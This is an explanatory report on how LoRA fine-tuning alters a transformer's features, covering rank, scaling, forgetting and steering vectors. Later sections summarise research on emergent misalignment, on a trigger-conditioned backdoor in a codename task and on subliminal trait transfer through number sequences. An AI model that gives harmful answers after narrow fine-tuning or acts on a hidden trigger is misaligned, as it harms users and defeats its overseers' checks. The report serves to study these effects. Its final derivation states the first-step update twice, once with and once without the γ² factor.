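# How LoRA fine-tuning changes a pretrained transformer's features, and when it overwrites what the model had learned

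## What LoRA changes in a transformer

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) fine-tunes a large neural network by training a small set of added parameters and leaving the original ones fixed. Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced it at Microsoft for language models in *LoRA* (2021), and it is now among the most widely used ways of adapting them.

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) from a very large body of general text. Fine-tuning then trains it on a much smaller dataset to teach it a task, a style or some new facts. In full fine-tuning every parameter may change, which is expensive. GPT-3, the largest model Hu and colleagues worked with, has 175 billion parameters, and each fully fine-tuned version takes up another 350 gigabytes. The LoRA version took 35 megabytes. The lower cost explains LoRA's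 popularity, but LoRA also restricts the form of the change so tightly that researchers can write it down and examine it. Hu and colleagues suggested that this would make it easier to study what happens to pretrained features during fine-tuning.

### The residual stream and the weight matrices

Nearly all current language models are transformers. For each token in its input, a transformer maintains a vector, a list of hundreds to tens of thousands of numbers, known as the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel. The stream begins as an encoding of the token. Each layer then "reads" from it by multiplying it by a matrix, does some computation, and "writes" by adding the result back in. Leaving aside a rescaling step, the stream after any layer is a plain sum:

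stream = token encoding + everything the attention blocks have written + everything the feed-forward blocks have written

Later layers cannot overwrite an earlier contribution. They can only cancel it by adding its negative.

LoRA acts on the weight matrices in a transformer's attention and feed-forward blocks. An attention block moves information between positions in the text. It has many heads working in parallel, each with four weight matrices. The query and key matrices, W_Q and W_K, set how much each position draws on the others. The value matrix, W_V, determines what is carried across, and the output matrix, W_O, writes it into the stream at the destination. A feed-forward block (also called an MLP) processes each position separately. Its first matrix maps the stream into a wider hidden layer, a simple nonlinear function acts on each hidden unit, and a second matrix maps the result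 back. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) says that attention mainly routes information, while feed-forward blocks transform features and often retrieve facts.

An attention head reads from and writes to a small subspace of the residual stream, often 64 or 128 dimensions, so two heads can write to separate subspaces and never interact. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) states that an earlier component can influence a later one exactly when the subspace it writes to aligns with the subspace the later one reads from. So a large write in a direction that no later component reads has no effect on the output.

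### Features as directions

Much research on the internals of transformers relies on the linear representation hypothesis, under which a property of the input, such as being in French, corresponds to a fixed direction φ in the space of activations (the vectors a model computes as it runs). Under this hypothesis, the dot product φ·h measures how strongly the property is present in an activation h, and adding a multiple of φ to h shifts the model's behaviour accordingly. An activation is roughly a weighted sum of such directions. Here, a "feature" is such a direction that later layers use.

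Treating a feature as a single direction in activation space is an approximation. Barez and colleagues define a feature more loosely, as any geometric structure whose activation predicts a concept and causally affects its expression, and they list evidence for and against the single-direction view. Researchers can detect many concepts in activations with a linear classifier, and can make a model more or less likely to refuse a request by moving its activations along one direction. But other representations are curved or spread over several interacting subspaces, and a direction that steers refusal may not be the only place where the model represents refusal.

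Models also seem to hold more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. A space of d dimensions has room for only d perpendicular directions, so any further features must overlap at least slightly with others. A change along one feature's direction would then slightly affect the features that overlap with it. Barez and colleagues still consider superposition in large language models a hypothesis, partly because single neurons can respond to several unrelated concepts for other reasons.

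### The update itself

Take one pretrained weight matrix W0 with d rows and k columns. LoRA freezes it and has the model compute instead with

W = W0 + γBA

where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and γ is a fixed scaling factor. For an input x the layer's output becomes W0x + γB(Ax). The matrix A condenses the input to r numbers, and B expands those r numbers into an output of full size. The rank r is typically far below d and k. Whatever training does to A and B, their product can never have rank above r.

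Full fine-tuning trains all 16,777,216 entries of a 4096 by 4096 matrix. LoRA trains only A and B, which at rank 8 have 8 × (4096 + 4096) = 65,536 entries in total, 1/256 as many. At rank 1 they have 8,192.

Hu and colleagues set γ = α/r, where α is a constant the user picks, so that changing the rank would not require retuning other settings. Kalajdzievski (2023), in *A Rank Stabilization Scaling Factor for Fine-Tuning with LoRA*, showed that this divides by too much. As r grows, the gradients (which determine how training adjusts each parameter) shrink, and learning slows. The paper proves that, up to a constant, only γ = α/√r keeps the adapter's outputs and gradients at a stable size in the limit of large r, and calls this variant rsLoRA. In a test on Llama 2 at ranks from 4 to 2048, the original scaling reached a similar loss at every rank, whereas higher ranks did better with rsLoRA.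 With α = 16 and r = 64, γ is 0.25 under the original rule and 2 under rsLoRA. An experiment that varies the rank and holds α fixed therefore also varies γ, and both changes may affect its results.

Training starts with B at zero and A filled with random numbers, so BA is zero and the model is initially identical to the pretrained one. Hu and colleagues drew the numbers in A from a Gaussian. *MAP* (2025) gives the Kaiming distribution, which sets their spread according to the layer's size, as the typical choice.

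The initial values of A and B also shape the first training steps. Write G for the gradient that full fine-tuning would apply to the whole matrix. The gradient for A is γBᵀG, which is zero while B is zero, so only B moves at first. Under plain gradient descent, the first change to W is proportional to −GAᵀA, which is the full fine-tuning step filtered through the r random input directions that A started with. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) accordingly describes a LoRA adapter as a gradient compressor. Once B is no longer zero, A begins to move too, and the input directions that the update depends on start to change.

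Users also choose which matrices to adapt, so two studies of LoRA may have changed quite different parts of a model. Hu and colleagues adapted only attention matrices, in most experiments W_Q and W_V. In *LoRA Without Regret*, Schulman (2025) found that LoRA on attention alone did worse than LoRA on all the weight matrices, even when a higher rank gave the attention-only version the same number of trainable parameters.

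### Reading one direction and writing another

At rank one the method is at its most transparent. B is then a single column b and A a single row a, and the update adds

γ b (a·x)

to the layer's output. The dot product a·x measures how much of the direction a the input contains. The layer then writes that amount, times γ, along b. An update of rank r is a sum of r such terms.

For a two-dimensional example, let W0 be the diagonal matrix with entries 3 and 1, which triples the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged. Let a = (1, 0), b = (0, 1) and γ = 1.

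| Input | Output of W0 | Added by the update | Output of W |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (3, 0) | (0, 1) | (3, 1) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 1) |
| (1, 1) | (3, 1) | (0, 1) | (3, 2) |

The input (1, 0) lies along a, so it acquires a new component in the output. The input (0, 1) is perpendicular to a, and the update leaves it alone. The third input lies only partly along a, and it receives the whole of the write, because the update responds to the component along a whatever else the input contains. Fine-tuning on one kind of input can in this way alter the output for another kind that shares the direction a. (In the language of associative memory, a acts as a key and b as a value.)

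The meaning of a and b depends on the matrix being updated. In W_O or the second feed-forward matrix, b is a direction in the residual stream, where any later layer can read it. In W_V, a is a direction in the residual stream, while b is a direction in the head's smaller space. A change to W_Q alters which positions the head attends to but adds no content of its own.

### Singular values and singular vectors

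To compare a matrix before and after fine-tuning, researchers often use the singular value decomposition. It splits any matrix M into terms of the same read-and-write form:

M = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The input directions v₁, v₂ and so on are mutually perpendicular unit vectors, and so are the output directions u₁, u₂ and so on. The matrix maps each v to its partner u and scales it by the singular value σ. By convention, the largest σ comes first, and the number of nonzero ones is the matrix's rank. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) uses this ordering to identify a matrix's most important axes of transformation.

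In the example, W0 has singular values 3 and 1, and each coordinate axis is both the input and output direction for one of them. The update has one nonzero singular value, 1, with input direction (1, 0) and output direction (0, 1). Throughout this report, update strength means the largest singular value of γBA. For a rank-one update, this equals γ times the product of the lengths of a and b.

The sum W has rows (3, 0) and (1, 1), and its singular values are about 3.18 and 0.94. Its leading output direction has turned about 20 degrees, from (1, 0) to roughly (0.94, 0.35), while its leading input direction has turned only about 6 degrees. The update has mixed with the existing terms of the decomposition rather than adding a separate one, so the leading term is slightly stronger and tilted. The old direction is still easy to recognise here, but in large models LoRA sometimes produces a leading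 singular vector that resembles none of the pretrained matrix's singular vectors. Shuttleworth and colleagues call this an intruder dimension.

### What freezing preserves

LoRA never changes the numbers in W0. Hu and colleagues point out that a user can add γBA to the weights for deployment and subtract it later to recover the original matrix. But while the adapter is in use, the model computes with the sum, so leaving W0 unchanged does not guarantee that the model's old knowledge is safe. In the example, the entries 3 and 1 are still stored, but the input (1, 0) no longer gives (3, 0). Later layers, including any without an adapter, also receive different inputs from those they received in pretraining.

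Kalajdzievski (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* that a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model forgot some of what it had learned under LoRA at every rank tested from 8 to 256. Freezing the pretrained weights guarantees that removing the adapter undoes the damage, but it does not guarantee that the damage is small while the adapter is in place.

### How researchers measure forgetting

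Forgetting means that fine-tuning has made the model worse on data or tasks it could handle after pretraining. Researchers have measured it in several ways.

One measure of forgetting is the model's prediction loss on text like that used in pretraining. Shuttleworth and colleagues measured this for RoBERTa, a small language model, on a sample of its pretraining data. Kalajdzievski's variant scores the fine-tuned model against the original model's predictions on encyclopedic text instead of the true next token. The rationale is that if the original model predicted some text badly, it had little knowledge of that text to forget.

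Researchers can also measure forgetting with benchmarks unrelated to the fine-tuning task. For LLaMA2-7B, Shuttleworth and colleagues averaged scores on three tests of common sense and science reasoning. *InstructReplay* (2026) averages the declines on five benchmarks in areas such as mathematics and coding, and counts any improvement as zero so that a gain on one benchmark cannot offset a loss on another.

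The narrowest measure is recall of particular facts. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) starts with 1,106 facts that a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model recalled correctly before fine-tuning. It tests only the 422 whose answers do not appear in the prompt, since a model could get the rest right by copying. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) keeps facts the model knew well out of the training data and tests the model on them afterwards.

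These measures can disagree about the same model. Averages are one reason. Kalajdzievski fine-tuned the Llama 2 chat model on 6,400 instruction examples and tested it on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Accuracy slipped from 54.1% to 52.0%, which looks like very little forgetting, yet the fine-tuned model gave the same answer as the original on only 67.2% of the questions. Some of the changed answers must have gone from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, and the two nearly cancelled. (Some will have gone from one wrong answer to another, so the 32.8% that changed is not itself a measure of lost knowledge.)

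Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, therefore count right-to-wrong and wrong-to-right flips separately, because recalling one US president does not make up for forgetting another. Some flips happen by chance, however. If two models guess independently at random on two-option questions, the first will be right and the second wrong on about 25% of them, which would count as "forgetting" even though neither model knew the answers. Harmon and colleagues estimate the rate of chance flips from the models' overall accuracies and the number of options, then subtract it. By their formula, chance would account for right-to-wrong flips on about 7% of the ARC questions, which have four options. That estimate is probably too high, because the formula assumes that the two models guess independently, and a fine-tuned model is likely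 to repeat many of its parent's guesses.

A model that answers a question wrongly may still have the knowledge. Harmon and colleagues found that a model with further training on code might answer a question about the US president and then continue into code, often with other answers embedded in it, which made its answer hard to extract. Including a few worked examples in the prompt reduced this problem. A benchmark would count the failed answers as forgotten history, although much of what the model had lost was the habit of answering in the expected form. Some researchers therefore also measure changes inside the model. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026), which works with an artificial grammar, tracks prediction loss and the similarity of the model's hidden representations. It distinguishes a fast suppression of behaviour from a slower drift in the underlying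 representations.

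## Why a low-rank update can change behaviour broadly

A single rank-one adapter trained on risky financial advice can make a model give harmful answers to ordinary questions on other subjects, even though its update reads from only one direction and writes to only one. An adapter trained only on lists of numbers can change the animal a model names as its favourite. The algebra of the update explains part of these broad effects, and the content of the fine-tuning data explains much of the rest.

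### Few parameters, low rank and small effect

People often call LoRA updates "small", which can mean that they have few trainable parameters, a low rank or a weak effect. An update can have any one of these properties without the others.

The rank of an update doesn't limit how many entries of a weight matrix it can change, or how large those changes can be. A rank-one update γbaᵀ changes the entry in row i and column j by γbᵢaⱼ, so it can change every entry of a 4096 by 4096 matrix at once. If the vectors a and b are long enough, the update can be much larger than the original matrix W0. By contrast, adding 0.001 times the identity matrix is an update of rank 4096, but it shifts each output by only a thousandth of the input's length. Rank is also different from the number of trainable parameters. Rescaling W0 to (1 + t)W0 trains only the number t, but the update tW0 has the same rank as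 W0 whenever t is nonzero.

A low-rank update can still contain many parameters. According to *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025), rank-one LoRA recovered 73–90% of the reasoning performance that full fine-tuning gave Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct, with about 0.03% as many trainable parameters. That is roughly ten million parameters, spread over many weight matrices whose contributions to the residual stream can add up.

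### The intrinsic-dimension argument

The best-known explanation of why so few parameters suffice predates LoRA. Aghajanyan, Gupta and Zettlemoyer (2021), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, restricted training to a random slice of the space of all parameters:

θ = θ₀ + Pz

Here θ₀ holds the D pretrained parameters, z holds d trainable numbers, and P is a fixed random map from d dimensions to D. The intrinsic dimension of a task is the smallest d at which training z alone reaches 90% of the performance of full fine-tuning. For RoBERTa on a paraphrase recognition task, about 200 numbers were enough. Larger models and models with more pretraining tended to need fewer.

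A random subspace of 200 dimensions, in a space of hundreds of millions, would almost certainly miss a rare solution. Since it did contain a good one, good solutions must be plentiful around the pretrained weights, and fine-tuning needs few degrees of freedom to find one. In proposing LoRA, Hu and colleagues added their own hypothesis that the change each weight matrix needs also has a low rank.

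That last step does not follow from the others. Even with d = 1, the random map P spreads the one trainable number over every entry of every matrix, and the resulting change to each matrix almost always has full rank. The evidence for the low-rank hypothesis is that LoRA works, which the intrinsic-dimension experiments did not test.

The argument also does not show that LoRA and full fine-tuning reach the same solution. If there are many good solutions, two methods can score equally well on a task with solutions that are far apart. The 90% threshold applies only to the fine-tuning task. Two solutions that agree on that task may behave quite differently on other inputs, which is where broad changes in behaviour and forgetting show up.

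### How one update pushes every input the same way

Let m be the average input to a layer over many kinds of text, and write any particular input as x = m + z, where z is its deviation from the average. A rank-one update then adds

γb(a·x) = γb(a·m) + γb(a·z)

The first term, γb(a·m), is the same for every input, while the second, γb(a·z), varies and averages to zero. If a·m is much larger in magnitude than a·z typically is, the update adds nearly the same vector to the layer's output whatever the text is about. This happens only if the inputs share a sizeable common component and the vector a points at least partly along it. Transformer activations commonly meet the first condition because their average is usually far from zero.

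Suppose a layer receives four inputs, each with three coordinates. The first coordinate is always 5, the second distinguishes cooking from law, and the third is nonzero only when the text mentions a certain codename. Their average is m = (5, 0, 0.5). The table shows a·x for two rank-one updates. When γ = 1, this is the amount of b that each update adds.

| Input | x | a = (1, 0.2, 0) | a = (0, 0, 1) |
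|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking question | (5, 1, 0) | 5.2 | 0 |
| Law question | (5, −1, 0) | 4.8 | 0 |
| Poem | (5, 0, 0) | 5.0 | 0 |
| Text with the codename | (5, 0, 2) | 5.0 | 2 |

With a = (1, 0.2, 0), the update adds close to 5b to the layer's output for every input. With a = (0, 0, 1), it changes the output only for the text with the codename. Both updates have rank one, and with the same b their strengths differ by only 2%, so neither rank nor strength determines how many inputs an update affects. An update of rank 64 can also add nearly the same vector for every input, if A maps every input to nearly the same 64 numbers.

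The training data help to decide which of these an adapter learns. Suppose the layer receives input xᵢ on training example i, and let gᵢ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output, so that moving the output along −gᵢ lowers the loss. The gradient for the weight matrix is the average of gᵢxᵢᵀ. If m now stands for the average training input and ḡ for the average of the gᵢ, this splits into two parts:

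average of gᵢxᵢᵀ = ḡmᵀ + average of (gᵢ − ḡ)(xᵢ − m)ᵀ

The term ḡmᵀ has rank one and maps the common component m to the direction ḡ. A step against it therefore shifts the layer's output in the same direction for every input that shares m. The remaining term accounts for changes specific to particular inputs.

The calculation also applies to full fine-tuning, which follows both terms. LoRA follows a filtered version of both and, at low rank, has less capacity for the input-specific changes. When every training example requires the same change, ḡ is large and either method should learn a constant push. If the required changes differ between examples, they largely cancel in ḡ. Rank should matter most when a constant push and a set of input-specific changes would both fit the data. The calculation covers only one layer and one training step, so experiments are needed to show whether trained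 models behave this way.

### Adapters that act as steering vectors

*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that LoRA adapters often amount to a steering vector, which is a fixed vector that researchers add to a model's activations to shift its behaviour.

They studied cases where a fine-tuned model learns something its training data implied but never stated. In one task, they trained Gemma 3 12B always to choose the risky option (or always the safe one) without labelling either, then tested whether the model would describe itself as risky. In another, the training data gave distances and directions between "City 12345" and known cities, and they tested whether the model could identify the city and give facts about it. A third task followed the same design, using numerical functions under codenames.

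Wang and colleagues studied a rank-64 adapter that modified one matrix in a single layer. They recorded its output at 20 tokens of a training example and 20 tokens of a passage about the battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all pairs of these 40 vectors lay along the same line, with cosine similarities close to 1 in absolute value. The adapter could have written in 64 directions, so the rank limit cannot explain why it used essentially one on both texts.

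An absolute cosine ignores both the length and the sign of a vector, so this result alone does not show that the push was constant. To test this more directly, Wang and colleagues extracted the shared direction, gave it an average length and added it unconditionally. On the functions task, this reproduced the adapter's effect in early layers, though less reliably and with weaker generalisation. They also trained steering vectors from scratch, without an adapter, and these matched or beat LoRA on every task except one involving a backdoor. For a model trained to be safe, the words in the model's vocabulary closest to the vector included "cautious" and "lowering".

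For the city and function tasks, the trained vectors were added only at the codename's own tokens, much like the selective update in the table. The effect still extended across many kinds of question, because a model that represents "City 12345" as Tokyo can use that to answer them. An update may change behaviour broadly because it acts on every input, or because it acts on a few inputs and many later computations use the result.

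A constant push can also produce behaviour that is not constant. In the backdoor task, the model was supposed to act riskily only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. A vector added to the last token of every prompt achieved this almost perfectly on new examples of the training format. Wang and colleagues suggest that it changes what the last token attends to, so that the token draws on the trigger when there is one. Consistent with this, the behaviour disappeared when they restored the original attention queries at that token. (Neither the vector nor LoRA enabled the model to report that it had a backdoor, so this was a success at conditional behaviour but not at the reasoning they set out to study.)

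Not every low-rank adapter reduces to a steering vector. *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* describes individual adapter directions that each respond to one interpretable property of the text. Steering along the learned directions gave inconclusive results. It had no noticeable effect until the additions were more than 50 times the normal size of the activations, and then the model mostly kept backtracking. An adapter that helps with many steps of a mathematical argument presumably has to add different things at different steps.

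### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

If narrow data produce a constant push, it should appear in many narrowly fine-tuned models, and under full fine-tuning too. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) examined 33 such models, built on seven base models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. Some had learned false facts from synthetic documents, and others had trained on harmful advice, a word-guessing game or number lists.

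For each one, they ran the original and the fine-tuned model on the same 10,000 samples of web text unrelated to the fine-tuning. They took the difference between the two models' middle-layer activations and averaged it at each of the first five token positions. Any information about the training data in this average must come from a change that the model also makes on unrelated inputs.

When Minder and colleagues translated the activation differences into tokens, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 tokens at the most informative position were relevant to the fine-tuning topic. Adding a magnified version of the difference back into the model made it write text resembling its training data. They also gave the results to an AI agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to work out the purpose of each model's fine-tuning. With five queries to the models, the agent identified the broad purpose 91% of the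 time. An agent without the activation results did so only 39% of the time, even with 50 queries.

To test whether the shift is useful, Minder and colleagues replaced the fine-tuned model's activation along the average difference with the original model's, leaving all other directions unchanged. For models trained on false facts, this made predictions on the fine-tuning documents worse in all three base models. It made predictions on ordinary pretraining text better in two of them. In the third, Gemma 3 1B, the effect on ordinary text was small and no different from that of control directions. The shift therefore helps the model on its training data but can hurt it on other text, which Minder and colleagues interpret as a form of overfitting. A common shift like this can also hide old facts that the model still stores.

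Most of the 33 models were LoRA fine-tunes, so Minder and colleagues retrained three base models on three sets of false facts with full fine-tuning. The trace was slightly stronger than under LoRA. In the fully fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, they could read the topic from the activations without subtracting the original model's activations.

Changing the data had a much larger effect. Adding one sample of ordinary pretraining text for every ten fine-tuning documents weakened the trace considerably, and with two samples for every document the steering results came close to those of an unmodified model. The gradient calculation would lead us to expect this, because a push that helps on every fine-tuning document becomes harmful once half the training text is about something else. The added text also made the models, especially Llama 3.2 1B, learn the false facts less well. Chat models, whose fine-tuning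 data are far more varied, showed little or no trace. In these experiments, the broad change in behaviour therefore came from narrow data, not from low rank.

### Rank-one adapters and emergent misalignment

A model shows emergent misalignment when training on one narrow kind of bad data, such as code with hidden security flaws, makes it tend to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Turner and colleagues produced this effect with a single rank-one adapter in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025). In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Soligo and colleagues reported that models with different fine-tuning represent the misalignment along similar directions. Given these results, an obvious candidate for the mechanism is a constant push in a "harmful" direction.

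Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, repeated the rank-one set-up on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with risky financial advice. They used α = 256, which at rank one makes γ 256 under either of the usual scaling rules. An update of the lowest possible rank therefore need not be weak. They had a language model judge 50 answers to each of eight harmless questions. Misalignment rose sharply during training on the risky advice, both with the rank-one adapter and with a rank-32 adapter on all modules.

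The result was sensitive to superficial features of the data. At first, about 40 examples of good advice seemed enough to realign the model, and further training on bad advice no longer misaligned it. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, they could misalign the realigned model again, and most of the apparent rapid recovery disappeared. They also found no consistent link between misalignment and sudden rotations of the adapter's vectors, which Turner and colleagues had reported as a sign of the change.

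*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) tests the effect of rank by training Qwen2.5-32B on 6,000 examples of insecure code, using LoRA at several ranks and full fine-tuning. The share of answers that were coherent but misaligned fell as rank increased, from 10.4% at rank 1 to 7.4% at rank 8, 5.1% at rank 32 and 1.3% at rank 64. Under full fine-tuning it was about 0.3%, and none of the combinations of learning rate and training length tested raised it much.

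They also measured a "persona" direction, the difference between average activations on misaligned and on aligned answers. LoRA moved the model's activations towards it, with a cosine of +0.17 at rank 1 and +0.05 at rank 64, while full fine-tuning on the same data moved them slightly away (−0.10). Here the two methods clearly did not reach the same solution. Drake and Eberstadt's reading is that a low-rank adapter has too little capacity to learn insecure coding as a separate skill, so it draws on a disposition that the model already has, which happens to help with the task. (That would be a case of amplifying an existing feature.)

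The strength of the update may have varied between these runs as well as its rank, because Drake and Eberstadt used rsLoRA, under which γ falls by a factor of eight between rank 1 and rank 64 if α stays the same. The rank-one model also gave the fewest coherent answers (79%, against 93% at rank 64), as one might expect if its update was stronger. But update strength is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the cosine measures the direction of the change and not its size. They also ran full fine-tuning with a penalty on distance from the pretrained weights, and concluded that the rank structure of the update mattered and its size did not.

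Even so, the benefit of full fine-tuning did not extend to other data. When Drake and Eberstadt trained on about 7,000 pieces of bad medical advice instead, full fine-tuning made about 22% of answers misaligned, compared with 1% after training on good medical advice. The effect of rank seen when training on insecure code was also absent in the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of the model, where misalignment was about 2% or less at every rank. So low rank can broaden the effects of training on a narrow dataset, but only for some combinations of data and model, and some datasets have broad effects even with full fine-tuning.

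A broad change in behaviour can also persist when its readable trace in the activations weakens. Minder and colleagues retrained misaligned models with ordinary conversations mixed into the harmful advice. The trace weakened, but most of the misalignment remained, and the topic of the advice made far more difference than the mixing did. In Drake and Eberstadt's experiments, removing the persona direction from a model's activations reduced the misalignment caused by openly harmful data only from 21% to 10%. A constant push explains a good part of emergent misalignment, but probably not all of it.

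### Subliminal learning and LoRA

The strongest case that LoRA itself is responsible for broad changes in behaviour comes from subliminal learning. In the standard experiment, researchers use a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) to tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, then have it generate sequences of numbers. They discard outputs that contain anything but numbers and fine-tune a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on the rest. The student often then names the cat as its favourite animal.

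Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, traced this to a single vector. They found that the average shift the cat prompt causes in the teacher's activations points in a similar direction to the shift fine-tuning causes in the student's. Adding the student's shift vector to the original model gave it the preference without any training, and undoing the change along that vector in the student removed more than half of the effect. When they removed the vector from the teacher while it generated the numbers, a student trained on those numbers picked up almost none of the preference.

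A LoRA update can also change how a model represents kinds of input that never appeared in training. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) used rank-8 LoRA to train a model that handles both text and images on number sequences alone. In 53 of 56 students, the representations of unrelated pictures moved towards the teacher's favourite thing. The researchers then averaged the student's change on text tokens and added that fixed vector to every token of the original model. This moved the picture representations in the same direction, about twice as far as in the student. When students were used as the text encoder of an image generator, those whose teacher favoured cats led to more pictures of cats, but those whose teacher favoured a colour barely changed the pictures.

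Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argued that subliminal learning depends on low rank. They trained Qwen2.5-7B students on 10,000 examples at ranks from 1 to 512 and with full fine-tuning. The preference for cats, 9.5% in the original model, peaked at 39.0% at rank 8 and was down to 1.2% at rank 256. Other animals peaked at other ranks, but the curves generally had the same inverted-U shape, and the transfer disappeared under full fine-tuning. Blank and colleagues also saw subliminal learning only with low-rank training.

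Nief and colleagues also showed that the effect depends heavily on context. A student trained at rank 32 under Qwen's default system prompt named the wolf in 50.4% of answers when tested under the same prompt, but in only 12.9% with an empty one, close to the original model's 8.9%. Switching the adapter on only at the word "Qwen" in the prompt recovered most of the effect for the animals they tested, while switching it on everywhere else produced very little. The update resembles the selective one in the table more than the constant one, but it looks constant in the standard experiment because every prompt contains the word that triggers it.

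In November 2026, Feng, Springer and colleagues replied in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* that Nief and colleagues had used one learning rate (the size of each training step) for all ranks, although the lowest ranks need a much larger one in this set-up. When Feng and colleagues tuned the rate separately for each rank, the inverted U disappeared and transfer was strongest at the lowest ranks. With 25,800 examples, a rank-one student named the cat 87% of the time, while a fully fine-tuned student did so 3% of the time. They chose the learning rate that gave the strongest transfer without making the answers incoherent, so these figures show each method's best case rather than a typical run.

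LoRA is not necessary for subliminal learning, though it greatly reduces the amount of data required. When Feng and colleagues increased the data to 500,000 distinct examples, transfer became strong at every rank they tested and under full fine-tuning. Other restrictions on training had a similar effect to low rank. With 10,000 examples, a rank-256 adapter barely picked up the preference, but a penalty on the size of its weights raised transfer to about the level of an ordinary rank-8 adapter. The solution was not always low-rank, since full fine-tuning on large datasets transferred the preference without producing an update concentrated in a few directions.

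Feng and colleagues favour the explanation that the preference is a simple change that fits all the examples moderately well. A high-capacity student with little data can instead memorise individual sequences. A low rank or a weight penalty makes that harder, and so does a larger dataset, because each new sequence adds to what the student would have to memorise. At higher ranks, repeating the same 10,000 examples for 40 passes gave less transfer than two passes over 25,800 distinct ones.

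The gradient calculation offers a complementary explanation. Blank and colleagues found that the gradients from a steered teacher's data contain a small but consistent component along the steering direction. That component corresponds to ḡ, and the rest of each gradient is much larger and specific to its example. To the extent that these example-specific parts are random, averaging over N distinct examples shrinks them roughly in proportion to 1/√N, while ḡ stays the same size. Repeating examples does not shrink them further. Accumulated error may also matter. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) treats the student's task as recovering a known vector from noisy data, where an error almost undetectable in any single gradient can dominate the result after many steps.

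## Strengthening existing features versus creating new ones

Drake and Eberstadt suggested that low-rank adapters trained on insecure code drew on a disposition the model already had. When Hu and colleagues introduced LoRA, they had proposed more generally that the update strengthens features the model learned in pretraining but made little use of. An adapter might instead create a feature the model lacked. The consequences differ because later layers already respond to an existing feature in various ways, and an adapter that strengthens it will trigger all those responses.

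### Amplification, creation and new combinations

Three quantities determine how new a rank-one update γbaᵀ is relative to the frozen matrix W0, where a and b are unit vectors. The existing gain, b·W0a, measures how strongly W0 already writes along b when its input lies along a. The length of W0a measures how strongly W0 responds to a across all output directions, and the length of W0ᵀb is the largest output along b that W0 can produce from any unit-length input.

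Suppose W0 is diagonal with entries 3, 1 and 0, so it neither reads nor writes the third coordinate. The table shows four possible updates with γ = 1.

| Reads a | Writes b | Existing gain | Length of W0a | Length of W0ᵀb | Effect of the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | Doubles an existing gain |
| (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 3 | 1 | Links two directions already in use |
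| (0, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 | Responds to a direction W0 ignored |
| (1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 3 | 0 | Writes a direction W0 never wrote |

Only the update in the top row amplifies a feature. With the opposite sign, it would weaken the feature, which also happens in practice. *Comparing the learning dynamics of in-context learning and fine-tuning in language models* reports that supervised fine-tuning suppresses features irrelevant to the task, while learning from examples in the prompt preserves them.

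An update that links two directions the model already uses is hard to classify. Only the connection is new, so whether it counts as reuse or creation depends on the definition. Such updates are probably common. For example, when Wang and colleagues' model learned that "City 12345" was Tokyo, it already had a representation of Tokyo and could already process the codename's tokens.

In real models, a large weight matrix usually has some small gain between any two directions, so whether it already used a direction is a matter of degree, and researchers need to compare the gain with what random directions would give. A direction that is new to one matrix may also exist elsewhere in the model. For example, if layer 20 starts to write a refusal direction that only layer 15 wrote before, the update has created something new in layer 20's weights but has amplified an existing feature of the model.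 Researchers can compare weights to tell whether a direction is new to a matrix, but they need activations to tell whether it is new to the model.

### What the first training steps favour

Because B starts at zero, only B moves in the first step. Its gradient is γGAᵀ, where G is again the gradient for the whole matrix, so with learning rate η the deployed matrix changes by

−ηγ²GAᵀA

In the first step of gradient descent, full fine-tuning would change a weight matrix by −ηG, where G is the gradient of the loss and η is the learning rate. LoRA adds a product BA to the matrix, with B starting at zero and A random, so its first step changes the matrix by −ηGAᵀA. The factor AᵀA acts only on the input side, so LoRA's first step writes only in directions that the full step would also write in. At rank 8, with 4,096 input dimensions, A's random input directions capture on average about 0.2% of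 the squared length of G.

The effect of this restriction is easiest to see with one training example, whose input is x and whose output gradient is g. Then G = gxᵀ, and the two methods change the output for another input x′ as follows:

full fine-tuning: −ηg(x·x′)

LoRA: −ηγ²g(Ax·Ax′)

LoRA replaces the overlap between the inputs x and x′ with the overlap between their r-number summaries. If x and x′ are perpendicular and equally long, a full fine-tuning step on x leaves the output for x′ unchanged. A LoRA step typically changes it by about 1/√r as much as it changes the output for x, which is about 35% at rank 8 and 12.5% at rank 64. This change points either along g or opposite to it, at random.

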